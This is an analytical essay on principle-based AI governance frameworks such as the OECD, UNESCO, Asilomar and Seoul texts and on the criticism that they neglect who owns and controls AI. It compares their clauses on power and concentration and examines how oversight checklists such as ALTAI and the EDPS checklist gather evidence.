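# Principle-based frameworks for governing advanced AI, and the criticism that they neglect power

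## What a principle-based framework is and what power means here

A principle-based framework is a document that governs artificial intelligence (AI) by stating general values or duties, such as fairness or accountability, and leaves others to decide how to apply them. Governments, companies and civil society groups have published hundreds of them, as Yilma notes in *From Principles to Process* (2025). Organisations often apply a framework through a checklist, a fixed set of questions that an assessor answers about a system or organisation. Critics complain that a developer can answer every question well without anyone recording who owns the system, who can run it and who can switch it off.

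The history of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, illustrates the complaint. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* recounts that OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and presented that status as freedom from any need to earn a financial return. Just over three years later, it announced a "capped-profit" model, under which investors could earn returns up to a limit, so that it could spend more on computing power and staff. Suppose an assessor had filled in a checklist about one of OpenAI's models the day before this change and again the day after, recording whether the developers had tested the model for bias, documented its known limits and provided a channel for reporting harm. The answers would have been the same on both days because the model was the same, yet different people now had a claim on its earnings. The checklist may still have served its purpose, which is to catch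 a biased or badly tested model. But it would have missed the change in ownership because its unit of assessment (the thing being assessed) was the model, not the company.

### Principles, rules, standards and soft law

Informed consent in medical research provides an example of each of these. A US national commission addressed it in 1979 in *The Belmont Report*, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) still publishes. The commission used "principle" to mean a general judgement that justifies many particular prescriptions. The principle behind consent was respect for persons, which meant that researchers should treat people as autonomous agents and protect those with diminished autonomy.

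A rule prescribes a definite act in a definite situation. For example, before a study begins, the researcher must inform each subject of the procedure, its purposes and its risks, and of the right to withdraw at any time. Anyone who has the consent form can check whether the researcher complied. A standard, in the legal sense, is a criterion that somebody has to apply with judgement, such as one for deciding how much information is enough. The commission found two existing standards for this inadequate, namely what practitioners usually disclose and what a reasonable patient would wish to know. It tentatively suggested a third, the "reasonable volunteer", who knows that the procedure is not necessary for their own care and has to decide whether to take part anyway.

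The term soft law describes a text's legal force, not how general it is. Soft law consists of published commitments or standards that no court or regulator can enforce as they stand. The *Belmont Report* was soft law when it appeared, because it contained no specific recommendations for administrative action and the commission asked the department only to adopt it as a statement of policy. Soft law can still be closely related to binding regulation. According to an archived government page, the report's principles remain the basis of the binding HHS regulations on human subjects, and in 1991 fourteen other federal departments and agencies joined HHS in a uniform set of rules. AI governance has also moved from soft law to binding rules in some places. Yilma points out that the European Union had ethics guidelines before its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, whereas the British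 government issued a white paper of non-binding guidance.

Principles also differ from rights. A right belongs to somebody, and in most cases somebody else has the duty to honour it. Principles, on the account Yilma takes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, leave open both who must act and what exactly they must do. This bears directly on power, because nearly everyone can endorse the principle that "humans should be able to overrule an AI system" without agreeing on which humans should have that ability.

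The Belmont commission put principles above rules because rules often fail to cover complex situations, sometimes conflict, and are hard to interpret, so the people who write and apply them need something broader to reason from. The commission did not claim that principles would settle every case, and gave research on prisoners as an example. Respect for persons seems to require giving prisoners the same chance to volunteer as anyone else, but it also seems to require protecting them from the subtle coercion of prison life, and someone still has to decide between the two.

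### The medical model and its transfer to AI

While the philosopher Tom Beauchamp was drafting that text, he was also writing a textbook, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, with James Childress. It defended four principles: respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence (do no harm), beneficence (do good) and justice. The two disagreed about moral theory, with Beauchamp leaning towards judging acts by their consequences and Childress towards duties, but they found that they could work from the same principles. Critics named the approach "principlism".

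People who borrow the framework often overlook two of its features. First, the principles have no fixed ranking, and each is binding only until a weightier moral consideration overrides it, as when a threat to public health justifies quarantine. Second, the principles do not yield decisions directly. Users must *specify* them, by giving them definite content for a type of case, and *balance* them where they conflict. Even within medical ethics, some doubt that this works. Shea (2020), in *Forty Years of the Four Principles*, contends that nobody can specify "harm" or "benefit" without some theory of what is good for people, and that the four principles do not include one. If that is right, the outcome of a hard case depends less on the principles than on the values of whoever balances them.

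The principle-based approach spread to AI in several places at once. The best-known synthesis is Floridi and Cowls's *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019). They compared six prominent sets of AI principles, 47 principles in all, and found that the four principles of medical ethics captured most of the content. They added a fifth, explicability, which covers both intelligibility (how the system works) and accountability (who is responsible for the way it works). Their reason was that a small fraction of humanity was developing technologies that were already changing the lives of almost everyone else, and those affected needed to understand the technology and hold someone to account.

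The principles cover some aspects of power but not others. Accountability identifies a responsible party, but a company can name a responsible executive without disclosing who appoints or can dismiss that executive. Under autonomy, Floridi and Cowls ask that humans keep the power to decide which decisions to delegate to machines, and to take them back. This addresses how power is divided between people and machines, but not how it is divided among people, some of whom will delegate decisions on behalf of the rest.

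In medicine such gaps matter less, because other institutions fill them. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, describes what medicine has that AI development lacks. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and have fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to put the patient's interests first. Developers in private companies have no equivalent of the patient, and their companies' main duties are to shareholders. Medicine also has a long history of failures and corrections, which produced fairly detailed norms of conduct and tested ways of putting principles into practice, such as ethics review committees. A medical board can take away a doctor's licence and a patient can sue for malpractice, while the professional bodies for computing can do little more than expel a member, who in most countries can continue to write software.

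Mittelstadt acknowledges that hospitals and drug companies are under commercial pressure too, but argues that strict regulation keeps it from displacing the patient's interests. This seems sound for 2019, though the EU's AI Act has since introduced legal duties in an area where Mittelstadt found few. The Act applies to AI systems and the organisations behind them, and does not create a licensed profession. Even so, a framework that borrows the four principles does not gain the institutions that support them in medicine. The principles could leave out who may stop a doctor because licensing boards, ethics committees and courts already had that power.

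### Three steps towards a definition of power

The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), proposed the definition from which most later ones start: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. A man on a street corner who "commands" passing drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, since they would keep to the right anyway. A policeman who turns the traffic off its usual course does. Dahl put the amount of power, M, as a difference between two probabilities:

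M = P(B does x, if A acts) − P(B does x, if A does not act)

Suppose a student has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and the chance rises to 99 in 100 when the professor threatens to fail anyone who has not read it. The professor's power over the student's holiday reading is then 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If the two probabilities were equal, the professor would have no power over it. By this measure, a safety committee that a company consults before every release has no power over releases if the company would release just as often whatever the committee advised.

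Dahl's measure is easiest to apply when there is an observable attempt to influence someone and an observable response. Political scientists objected in the early 1960s that some of the most effective power can't be observed this way, because those who hold it keep awkward issues from coming up for decision by sustaining values and procedures that confine debate to safe subjects. This became known as the second face of power, and it applies fairly easily to checklists. If every question on a checklist concerns bias, testing or documentation, a developer never has to answer questions about ownership. The omission may be deliberate, but habit or a narrow brief would have the same effect, and only evidence about how the list was drafted could show which explanation is right.

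The third step is domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not that power is used. The philosopher Philip Pettit gave the idea its current form. Gädeke (2019), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, quotes his three-part definition of domination as the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other person is in a position to make. The standard illustration is a kind slaveholder. The enslaved people may go for years without interference, but they are still unfree because everything depends on the slaveholder's goodwill. Dahl's formula already allows for unused power, at least in principle, because it compares what would happen in two situations. Domination also depends on whether anyone controls A. The policeman at the crossroads has power over the drivers but does not dominate them as long as the law and superior officers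 can hold him to account.

Pettit and like-minded theorists deny that self-regulation by the powerful can even reduce domination, and hold that only outside checks can (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Domination*, 2018, revised 2025). On this view, voluntary principles do not reduce a company's domination, even if it promises to use its models gently and keeps the promise. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies the idea to AI companies and holds that citizens of any state struggle to obtain a matching counter-power against them. It also welcomes the control over personal data that Apple and others offer because customers like it. That remedy fits poorly with the theory, because a company that grants such control for commercial reasons can usually withdraw it for commercial reasons too.

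The main objection to defining domination as the mere capacity to interfere is that it makes domination too common for the charge to carry much weight. Large, strong people can overpower small ones, and persuasive people can talk the gullible out of their savings. Some philosophers therefore want to restrict the term to actual or attempted interference. A better answer, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to count only what a person can do without risking a penalty. A strong neighbour does not dominate if assault reliably leads to prison. Gädeke goes further and locates domination in the social structures that give people unequal standing, so a mugger with a passing advantage over a victim need not be a dominator. The penalty version is the most usable for judging an AI framework, since an assessor can look up who can sanction or overrule a developer, and on what grounds.

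### Capability, capital and decision-making power

Dahl also distinguished power from its *base*, the resources an actor could exploit. The base is inert until someone exploits it. A US president's veto, for example, is part of the base, and threatening to use it is a means of exploiting that base. For AI, it helps to distinguish three such bases.

*Capability* is what an actor can do with the AI it controls, including unreleased models and the computing power to run them. It is now concentrated in companies, especially frontier developers, which train models that are among the most capable at the time. Just Security reports that academic institutions released most machine learning models in 2014, and that by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models in Stanford's AI Index.

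*Capital* is the money, chips and data centres that go into AI, and the ownership stakes that earn its returns. By the same account, private investment in AI was eighteen times greater in 2022 than in 2013, and in 2021 the US government's $1.5 billion for non-defence academic research in AI was about what Google spent on its subsidiary DeepMind alone. These figures are several years old, so they are better evidence of the direction of the shift than of its present size.

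*Decision-making power* is the ability to decide, or to block a decision, on training, releasing, using or stopping an AI system.

The three bases often go together, but an actor can have one without the others. A pension fund with non-voting shares in a developer has capital, but it cannot run the unreleased models or delay a launch. A young company may train a strong model on rented chips with money from an investor who can veto the release. It has capability but little of the other two. The regulator of a small country may have the legal authority to ban a system from the national market while owning no data centre and no model. Even then, having a base is not the same as having power. If the developer would rather leave a small market than change its product, the regulator can keep the system out but has almost no power, in Dahl's sense, over how anyone builds it.

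A record of holdings is a dated written account of who holds capability, capital and decision-making power, and of who can remove or overrule the holders. It needs a date because holdings change, as OpenAI's did. It needs to include who can remove or overrule the holders because otherwise a reader could not tell power under control from domination. As Dahl saw, comparing the bases of power gives only indirect evidence about power itself, which lies in what others can be expected to do in response. There is also no common scale for comparing power. Dahl could make ten students attend an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could keep about half the drivers near his office from overstaying their parking time. Dahl thought any answer about which of the two had more power would be arbitrary. A single "power score" that added an AI company's chips to its voting rights would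 be arbitrary for the same reason.

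## What the frameworks contain

Most of the well-known frameworks name similar values. They differ much more in who has to act on those values, and in what happens if nobody does. Seven questions bring out the differences:

1. Whom does the framework address?
2. How strong are its verbs?
3. What is its unit of assessment?
4. What triggers a duty?
5. Who verifies compliance?
6. What remedy follows a breach?
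7. Does any clause concern the holder of the system rather than the system itself?

Almost every clause mentions people somewhere, so deciding whether a clause concerns the holder requires a test. The OpenAI example suggests that a clause concerns the holder if a change of owner could alter whether it is met while the system stayed the same. A requirement to test for bias does not qualify, but a requirement that somebody outside the company can stop a release does, since a new owner may answer to different people.

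### Seven frameworks

In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 mostly wealthy member countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. The Recommendation contains five principles for everyone who works with AI and five recommendations to governments. The principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; human rights, fairness and privacy; transparency; safety; and accountability. The OECD updated its definition of an AI system in 2023 and revised the text more widely in May 2024, adding a clause on mechanisms to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm.

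The *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2021, is far longer. Its 141 paragraphs set out four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas, including data, gender, the economy and health.

An expert group appointed by the European Commission wrote the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The guidelines set seven requirements for AI systems, which cover human oversight, safety and technical reliability, privacy and data handling, transparency, fair treatment of different groups, the well-being of society and the environment, and accountability.

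Two frameworks deal specifically with the most advanced systems. In October 2023 the G7 governments published the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a list of eleven actions for organisations that develop such systems. The actions include testing for risks before and after release, reporting publicly on what a system can and cannot do, protecting it against theft and labelling the content it generates. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework stating what level of severe risk it would consider intolerable, and what it would do if a model came near that level.

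The other two come from outside government and industry associations. The *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, grew out of a conference in California. The institute surveyed the participants on competing drafts, and at least 90% of them supported each of the 23 principles on the final list. The institute also promotes *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which has 33 principles. According to the declaration's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), a coalition of faith groups, trade unions, conservative media figures and progressive campaigners wrote it in a series of workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. By early December 2026, 908 individuals and 313 organisations had signed it.

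### Applying the questions

Different parts of the same document can address different actors. The OECD calls on all "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active role in an AI system's life cycle, to implement its five principles, but the five recommendations that follow are for governments alone. AGORA's *OECD AI Principles (May 2024 update)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classifies the whole text as applying mainly to government rather than the private sector. This matters for power because the operative clauses on competition and on sharing the benefits of AI are both in the recommendations to governments. A company that builds its checklist from the five principles will therefore follow the document correctly while leaving those clauses out.

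The force of a framework's wording depends on who is speaking as well as on the verb. The OECD text relies on "should", and the organisation's recommendations are not legally binding. They do represent a political commitment, and the OECD expects adhering governments to do their best to carry them out. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* repeatedly uses "must", but its signatories cannot bind the companies they are addressing. The signatories' own commitment is also loose, since the Future of Life Institute describes them as agreeing with "the spirit" of the principles. The companies in Seoul used "commit", which is stronger than "should", and applied it to their own conduct.

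Under the OECD's safety principle, mechanisms should exist so that harmful systems "can be overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". The clause does not identify who may override the system or who decides when this is needed. A developer can satisfy it whether its chief executive alone controls the off-switch or the company shares control with a regulator.

Nearly all the frameworks use the AI system as their unit of assessment and cover it from design to retirement. UNESCO defines this life cycle unusually widely, to include "trade" and "financing", and counts anyone involved in at least one stage as an AI actor. Read literally, this gives investors ethical responsibilities, though these depend on each actor's role and need not match an engineer's. The policy paragraphs add little about investors beyond listing them among the people states should involve in setting norms.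 The Hiroshima and Seoul texts also cover the developer's procedures for managing risk, but they treat the organisation only as the manager of a system's risks.

Some duties apply to anybody who develops or uses AI, while others apply only under certain conditions. UNESCO calls for "final human determination" when a decision has irreversible or life-and-death consequences. The Seoul commitments have the most developed trigger, a risk threshold, but each company sets its own. If a company cannot keep the risk below its threshold, it has promised not to develop or deploy the model. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* would require review before development begins for highly autonomous systems "where controllability is not obvious", but it does not say to whom controllability must be obvious. None of the seven frameworks requires a fresh assessment because of a merger, a large investment or a change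 of control. OpenAI's move to a capped-profit model would not have triggered a duty under any of them.

Organisations and states mostly verify their own compliance. An OECD committee has to report on implementation within five years of the latest revision and at least every ten years after that, but its reports cover the recommendation as a whole, not any one company's record. UNESCO asks states to monitor their own policies, offers them methods for doing so, and encourages them to have companies consider appointing an independent AI ethics officer. Developers report on their own compliance with the Hiroshima code, and since 2025 they have done so through a voluntary scheme run by the OECD. The Seoul signatories agreed to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing their risks. Only the declaration demands overseers with "genuine authority to understand, prohibit, and override",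 but it does not identify an existing body with that authority or propose how to create one.

A remedy can be help for a person whom a system has harmed or a consequence for an organisation that has broken the framework. The intergovernmental texts deal with the harmed person. The OECD wants people to have the information they need to challenge an AI system's output, and UNESCO goes further and asks states for "strong enforcement mechanisms and remedial actions". Neither provides a penalty for a company or government that ignores the recommendation. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* proposes legal liability for developers and criminal penalties for some executives, but a legislature would first have to enact them.

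| Framework | Addressed to | Verbs and force | Unit of assessment | Trigger | Verifier | Remedy | Clause on the holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD (2019, revised 2024) | Governments; all AI actors | "Should"; not binding | AI system over its life cycle | A role in the life cycle; risk of undue harm | OECD committee, on overall implementation | Information for challenging an output | Competition and shared benefits, for governments |
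| UNESCO (2021) | Member states; guidance for all AI actors | Mostly "should", some "must"; voluntary | AI system, including its financing | Risk to human rights; irreversible decisions | Member states, with UNESCO's methods | States investigate and redress harm | Monopolies, cultural markets, boards |
| European Commission's expert group (2019) | Everyone who develops, deploys or uses AI | "Should"; voluntary | AI system | Development, deployment or use | The organisation; auditors for critical uses | Accessible redress | Unequal power between parties |
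| Asilomar (2017) | Researchers and developers; often nobody in particular | Mostly "should"; voluntary | Research and AI systems | Strict controls for self-improving systems | None | None, though causes of harm should be traceable | Power from control of advanced AI |
| G7 Hiroshima code (2023) | Developers of advanced AI | Imperatives; voluntary | Advanced system; developer's risk policies | Development and release | Developer's own reports | None for breach | None on ownership or competition |
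| Seoul commitments (2024) | Companies that sign | "Commit"; voluntary | Frontier model; company's safety framework | Risk threshold set by the company | Company; outsiders optional | None for breach | Internal roles only |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) | AI companies and, by implication, lawmakers | "Must" and "should"; no legal force | Systems, companies and executives | Doubtful controllability; risk to children; harm | Independent overseers, not identified | Proposed civil and criminal liability | Monopoly, bailouts, capture |

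### What the counting studies found

Seven documents are a small sample of the literature. Yilma reports that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch had 173 sets of guidelines in its inventory by January 2024. Several teams have tried to describe the whole field by counting how many documents contain each principle.

The most widely used count is *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019), by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena. According to *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the team found 84 documents using a standard protocol for systematic reviews, and two researchers coded the contents by hand. They grouped the resulting 63 codes under 11 principles. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents (87%), justice and fairness in 68 (81%), and solidarity, the least common, in 6 (7%).

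*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld and colleagues, 2020) sorted the principles in a selection of 36 prominent documents into eight themes. A document counted towards a theme if it contained at least one of the theme's principles. All 36 documents covered fairness and non-discrimination to some extent, and 94% covered transparency and explainability. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa and colleagues, 2023) sorted the principles in 200 documents into 17 categories. Roughly four in five documents mentioned transparency, and about three in four mentioned fairness. Neither paper gave solidarity its own category, though *Worldwide AI Ethics* had one that combined cooperation, fair competition and open-source software.

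The three studies agree on which principles are common, despite their different samples and categories. They are much less informative about power, because the results depend on how the researchers drew up the categories. In the table of codes that Carroll and colleagues reproduce from the 84-document study, "distribution" comes under justice and fairness, together with "(non-)bias" and "accessibility". A document containing only a call for unbiased training data therefore counts towards the same total as one containing a call for a wider distribution of wealth. The Asilomar principle on the power that comes from controlling advanced AI is titled "Non-subversion", which the table lists under non-maleficence, so the clause most directly about power would count as an instance of "do no harm". The table has no code for ownership, competition or concentration.

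Counts also miss the differences that the seven questions bring out, since a "should" for governments and a commitment by a company each add one to the total. The documents are also not independent of each other. The sentence "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems" appears in both the Asilomar list and *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. In a count, this repetition would look like growing agreement, but it may only show that one group of drafters had read the other's work.

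Solidarity may be rare simply because few people care about it, and a study by Carroll and colleagues provides some support for this. They asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between AI services with different ethical features. Privacy, fairness and transparency mattered most overall, while sustainability and solidarity mattered relatively little. But the participants were choosing medical, financial and educational services as consumers, so their choices don't show who they think should own the companies behind those services, or whether they think the public should be able to overrule those companies.

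### Who gains and who decides under superintelligence

Distribution is one of the main concerns of one framework for advanced AI. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn ask what people should want from policy if AI comes to exceed human ability in practically every field. They call their method a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical object that assigns an arrow to every point on a map. They describe directions in which policy could improve from wherever it now stands, rather than an ideal society, and look for directions that people with very different values could accept. They group these desiderata (things to be desired) under four headings.

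*Efficiency* concerns getting the benefits of the technology without a disaster. It calls for rapid progress, enough work on safety, a way to stabilise the world if unrestrained development proves too dangerous, and a transition without too much turbulence.

*Allocation* has three parts. Universal benefit means that everyone alive at the transition should receive a share of the gains, because everyone will have been exposed to the risk whether or not they agreed to it. Magnanimity means that if a tiny fraction of a vastly larger stock of resources can satisfy many people's values, it should be used to do so. Continuity means keeping enough order and institutional stability for people to plan and trade, and preventing wealth and influence from becoming far more concentrated than the existing social contract allows.

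*Population* deals with digital minds. If some of these minds can suffer, they could be mistreated on an enormous scale inside computers, which the framework calls "mind crime". Because software is quick to copy, the framework also recommends coordinated decisions about how many new minds to create, so that their numbers do not outrun resources or upset political systems that give each person a vote.

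*Process* covers the quality of decisions. Those in charge should understand the technology, reason from first principles, act quickly when they have to and change course when circumstances change.

The allocation desiderata go well beyond a general wish that AI should benefit humanity, because they give a reason why even people with no stake in a developer have a claim on its gains. They address control less fully. Suppose AI made the world economy a hundred times larger and a single company controlled all of it. The company could pay every person twice today's average income and still keep 98% of output. That would meet the demand for universal benefit, and probably much of the demand for magnanimity, but everyone would depend on the company's willingness to keep paying.

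The continuity desideratum rules this case out, since no existing social contract allows so much concentration. But its benchmark is the present, so although it would restrain a newcomer about to take over the world economy, it gives people who are already poor or without influence no reason to expect a larger say. The demand for a means of stabilisation favours concentration, because any body that could halt dangerous development everywhere would have more decision-making power than any company has today. The process desiderata describe how wisely and quickly such a body should act, but they do not settle who appoints it or who can remove it.

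The desiderata are meant to cover only what is distinctive about superintelligence, and familiar demands such as elections, courts and public accountability may still apply. But anyone using the desiderata as a complete framework would have to add those demands.

### Clauses on distribution, competition and concentration

All seven frameworks have at least a general clause about wider benefit, and some have several, so the charge that they neglect power is too strong if it means that they never mention who gains. The OECD includes "reducing economic, social, gender and other inequalities" among the aims of its first principle, and asks governments to ensure that benefits are "broadly and fairly shared". UNESCO calls for the benefits to be "available and accessible to all", and gives the most technologically advanced countries "a responsibility of solidarity with the least advanced". It also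 asks states to ensure that AI does not widen the gap "between people living in wealth and poverty", and mentions "new taxation forms" among the ways to help workers who lose their jobs.

The European expert group included the just distribution of benefits and costs in its principle of fairness. *AI Ethics Guidelines*, a summary on an Austrian research portal, adds that under the group's requirement on well-being, AI should "benefit all human beings, including future generations". The Asilomar signatories wanted AI to "benefit and empower as many people as possible", and its economic gains to be "shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity". *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* has nearly the same clause on prosperity. The Hiroshima and Seoul texts contain less on distribution, and encourage developers to apply advanced AI to the world's greatest challenges. In all seven frameworks, the clauses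 on distribution set no figure or deadline and don't name who has to pay.

A few clauses concern access to capability. The OECD asks governments to foster access to an AI "ecosystem" that includes data and "computational and connectivity infrastructure", with special attention to small and medium-sized businesses. It also encourages governments to develop comparable indicators of AI research, development and deployment, which could one day help show where capability lies. UNESCO asks states to encourage companies to share data for research and public benefit and to promote the leadership of researchers from poorer countries.

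Competition and concentration get much less attention. The OECD's preamble lists competition among the things AI may affect unevenly. In its one operative clause on competition, the OECD asks governments to adapt their rules "to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI". The OECD also hopes, in the preamble, to make trustworthiness "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace", which treats competition as a reason for companies to behave well and not as a check on their size.

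UNESCO is more direct, warning that AI can concentrate cultural content, data, markets and income "in the hands of only a few actors". Its policy on culture also mentions "the risk of concentration in the cultural market". Its strongest clause asks states to prevent "abuse of dominant market positions, including by monopolies", whether the dominance is in "data, research, technology, or market". This covers much of what critics say is missing, but the clause is addressed to states and covers only abuse, so a company could hold a dominant position without breaching it. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* opposes the dominant position itself, saying that "AI monopolies that concentrate power" must be avoided. It also rejects government bailouts and exemptions from oversight for AI companies. The Asilomar, European, Hiroshima and Seoul texts have no operative clause on market concentration.

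Clauses about who makes decisions are the least common. UNESCO comes close to addressing domination when it says that no person or community should be "harmed or subordinated", including economically and politically, during any phase of an AI system's life. It also calls for poorer countries to take an active part in international discussions of AI governance, and for more women in top management and on boards of directors. A board with more women may decide differently, but the clause doesn't change the board's powers or the shareholders' power to replace it. The European guidelines call for particular attention to situations of unequal power or information, such as those between employers and workers. This warning covers the people on whom a company uses a system, but not the company's own position in society.

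Two clauses in the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar list concern power. The first is that the power that comes from controlling highly advanced AI should "respect and improve, rather than subvert" the civic processes on which a healthy society depends. The second is that superintelligence should serve "all humanity rather than one state or organization". Both clauses limit how a holder may use its power, but neither provides a way to take that power away.

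*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* goes furthest in addressing power. It says that decisions about AI's role in transforming work and civic life need democratic support, "not unilateral corporate or government decree", and that AI companies must not have "undue influence over rules that govern them". In 2017 the Asilomar signatories asked that it be possible to find out why a system had caused harm, and the declaration's 2026 version of that clause adds "as well as who is responsible". A developer could still comply after an accident without ever having disclosed who owns the company, appoints its board or can dismiss its chief executive.

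## How principles become a checklist

Turning a principle such as "human oversight" into a checklist requires deciding what counts as meeting it. The checklist's drafters have to choose a unit of assessment, write questions, decide who answers them and with what evidence, set thresholds, attach a consequence to each result and decide when to repeat the assessment. Each of these choices can change the result, even among people who agree completely about the principle.

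### Choosing what to assess

Most checklists start from a single system. Canada's federal departments, for example, must assess any automated system that makes or supports an administrative decision, such as whether somebody receives a benefit. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that only advise an officer, so a department can't avoid the assessment by having a person make the final decision. When a checklist covers only one system, most of its questions have a definite answer that somebody knows. The team that built a benefits system can say which data it used and how often the system made mistakes in testing.

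Assessing one system at a time works poorly for anything that builds up across systems. If ten departments buy software from the same supplier, each can fill in its form accurately, yet no form will show how far the government depends on that supplier. An assessment of a whole company can cover matters outside any one team's control, such as whether the safety staff can delay a release, but it also makes it easier for the company to answer with general policies and leave out its worst product.

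The unit of assessment could be as large as a city. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis on public space in Montréal, argues that a city should govern all the AI that influences its planning as a layer of public infrastructure, because otherwise market incentives and vendors' default settings will shape it. A city-wide assessment would reveal the shared supplier, but it is harder to say who would have to act on the finding.

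New Zealand's government begins with a short threshold assessment because assessing every system in full takes a lot of work. A team fills in the full *Algorithm Impact Assessment (AIA) Questionnaire* from data.govt.nz only if the decision maker who reviewed the short assessment directs it to. This saves effort on trivial systems, but a mistake in the short assessment could keep a serious one from being properly reviewed.

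### From requirement to question

The European guidelines of 2019 derived their requirement of human oversight from the principle of respect for human autonomy. Their drafters then wrote questions for each of the seven requirements. By the European Commission's count, more than 350 stakeholders took part in a pilot before the High-Level Expert Group on AI published *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020).

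In the part on oversight, an organisation first ticks whichever of three arrangements apply. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. With a human on the loop, people can intervene while designing the system and then monitor it in operation. A human in command can oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic and social effects, and decide whether, when and how to use it. Four more questions cover training for the overseers, ways of detecting and responding to harmful effects, a "stop button" or other procedure for safely aborting an operation, and special measures for systems that learn or act autonomously.

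ALTAI's question about a human in command is the closest it comes to addressing decision-making power. But an organisation only has to tick a box to confirm that such a person exists, so a chief executive with a controlling stake would satisfy the question as well as a public official would.

The question about the stop button has a different weakness, because a developer can truthfully answer with a bare yes even if any operator who pressed the button would lose their job. "Who last used the stop procedure, and what happened next?" would be harder to answer without revealing this. Yes-or-no questions are still useful because they are quick to answer, the answers are easy to compare, and a plain "no" is hard to disguise. The expert group also meant its list to prompt reflection, and told organisations to add or drop items to suit their sector.

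### The evidence behind a yes

ALTAI doesn't specify what evidence should support each answer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has since published a more detailed *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). It builds on the EDPS's earlier analysis, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The checklist is meant for self-assessment, but an outside assessor could ask to see most of what it lists. In the table below, the evidence comes from the checklist, and the warning signs are what an assessor might infer if that evidence is missing.

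| ALTAI question | Evidence an assessor could accept | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Does a human oversee the system? | A task description that states the power to override; a workload limit for each shift | Operators have more cases than they can read |
| Have the overseers had training? | Exercises based on known failures; tests of operators deciding without the system | A single introductory session |
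| Can the organisation detect and respond to harmful effects? | Planted errors, with records of how many the operators caught and how fast | No overrides on file and no test that would explain why |
| Is there a stop procedure? | Formal authority to halt the whole system without reprisal | Operators need permission from a manager whose targets would suffer |

Records like these still need a threshold, and the most obvious measure, the override rate, is hard to interpret. If operators override one recommendation in a thousand, the system may be very accurate, or the operators may have stopped checking. A supervisor can test this by planting errors. If operators catch only 10 of 40 planted wrong recommendations, inattention explains much of the low override rate. A high rate is also a concern, since the EDPS holds that a system that needs frequent intervention to work properly should stay out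 of production until it is fixed. The checklist sets no pass mark for either the override rate or the share of planted errors caught, so an organisation has to choose its own, preferably before it sees the results.

People can answer a checklist question sincerely and still be badly wrong. When the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) looked into automated recruitment tools, most employers believed that people were meaningfully involved and that the tools therefore only supported their decisions. The evidence the ICO saw indicated that the employers were in practice making solely automated decisions. A checklist that recorded only what the employers believed would have shown human oversight almost everywhere.

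The EU's AI Act requires overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary competence, training and authority, as *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* explains. Authority is the hardest of these to establish from documents. For example, an operator may have the right to halt a system but no say in whether management restarts it.

Even good evidence does not settle conflicts between principles. The EDPS checklist includes an interface that hides sensitive data unless a reviewer strictly needs it, which protects privacy. But a reviewer who can't see an applicant's ethnicity or disability may be unable to tell that the system treats some groups worse. Somebody has to decide what the reviewer strictly needs, just as users of the four medical principles have to specify and balance them. A form with one box for privacy and another for fairness does not show who made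 that decision or why.

### Who answers

The organisation under assessment usually completes the checklist itself. For ALTAI, the expert group recommends a mixed team, with developers, data scientists, procurement officers, lawyers, managers and the staff who will work with the system. These people know things that no outsider could find out quickly, and they can fix a fault as soon as they discover it, but they also have an interest in the result. The Insight Centre's *How to complete ALTAI*, which accompanies an online version, states that the results rest on the organisation's own assessment and serve only to identify areas for improvement. The expert group does not guarantee that a system assessed in this way meets the seven requirements.

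Canada adds some outside scrutiny. Officials complete the questionnaire themselves, but they must publish the final results and supply documents on request. Systems above the lowest impact level also need peer review. However, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the department that commissions a review also selects the reviewers. A fully independent audit, which the EDPS includes among its items, would remove that conflict of interest at a higher cost. The auditor would still depend on the organisation's own records, because an auditor can't tell whether an override log is complete without having seen it.

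### A scored example from Canada

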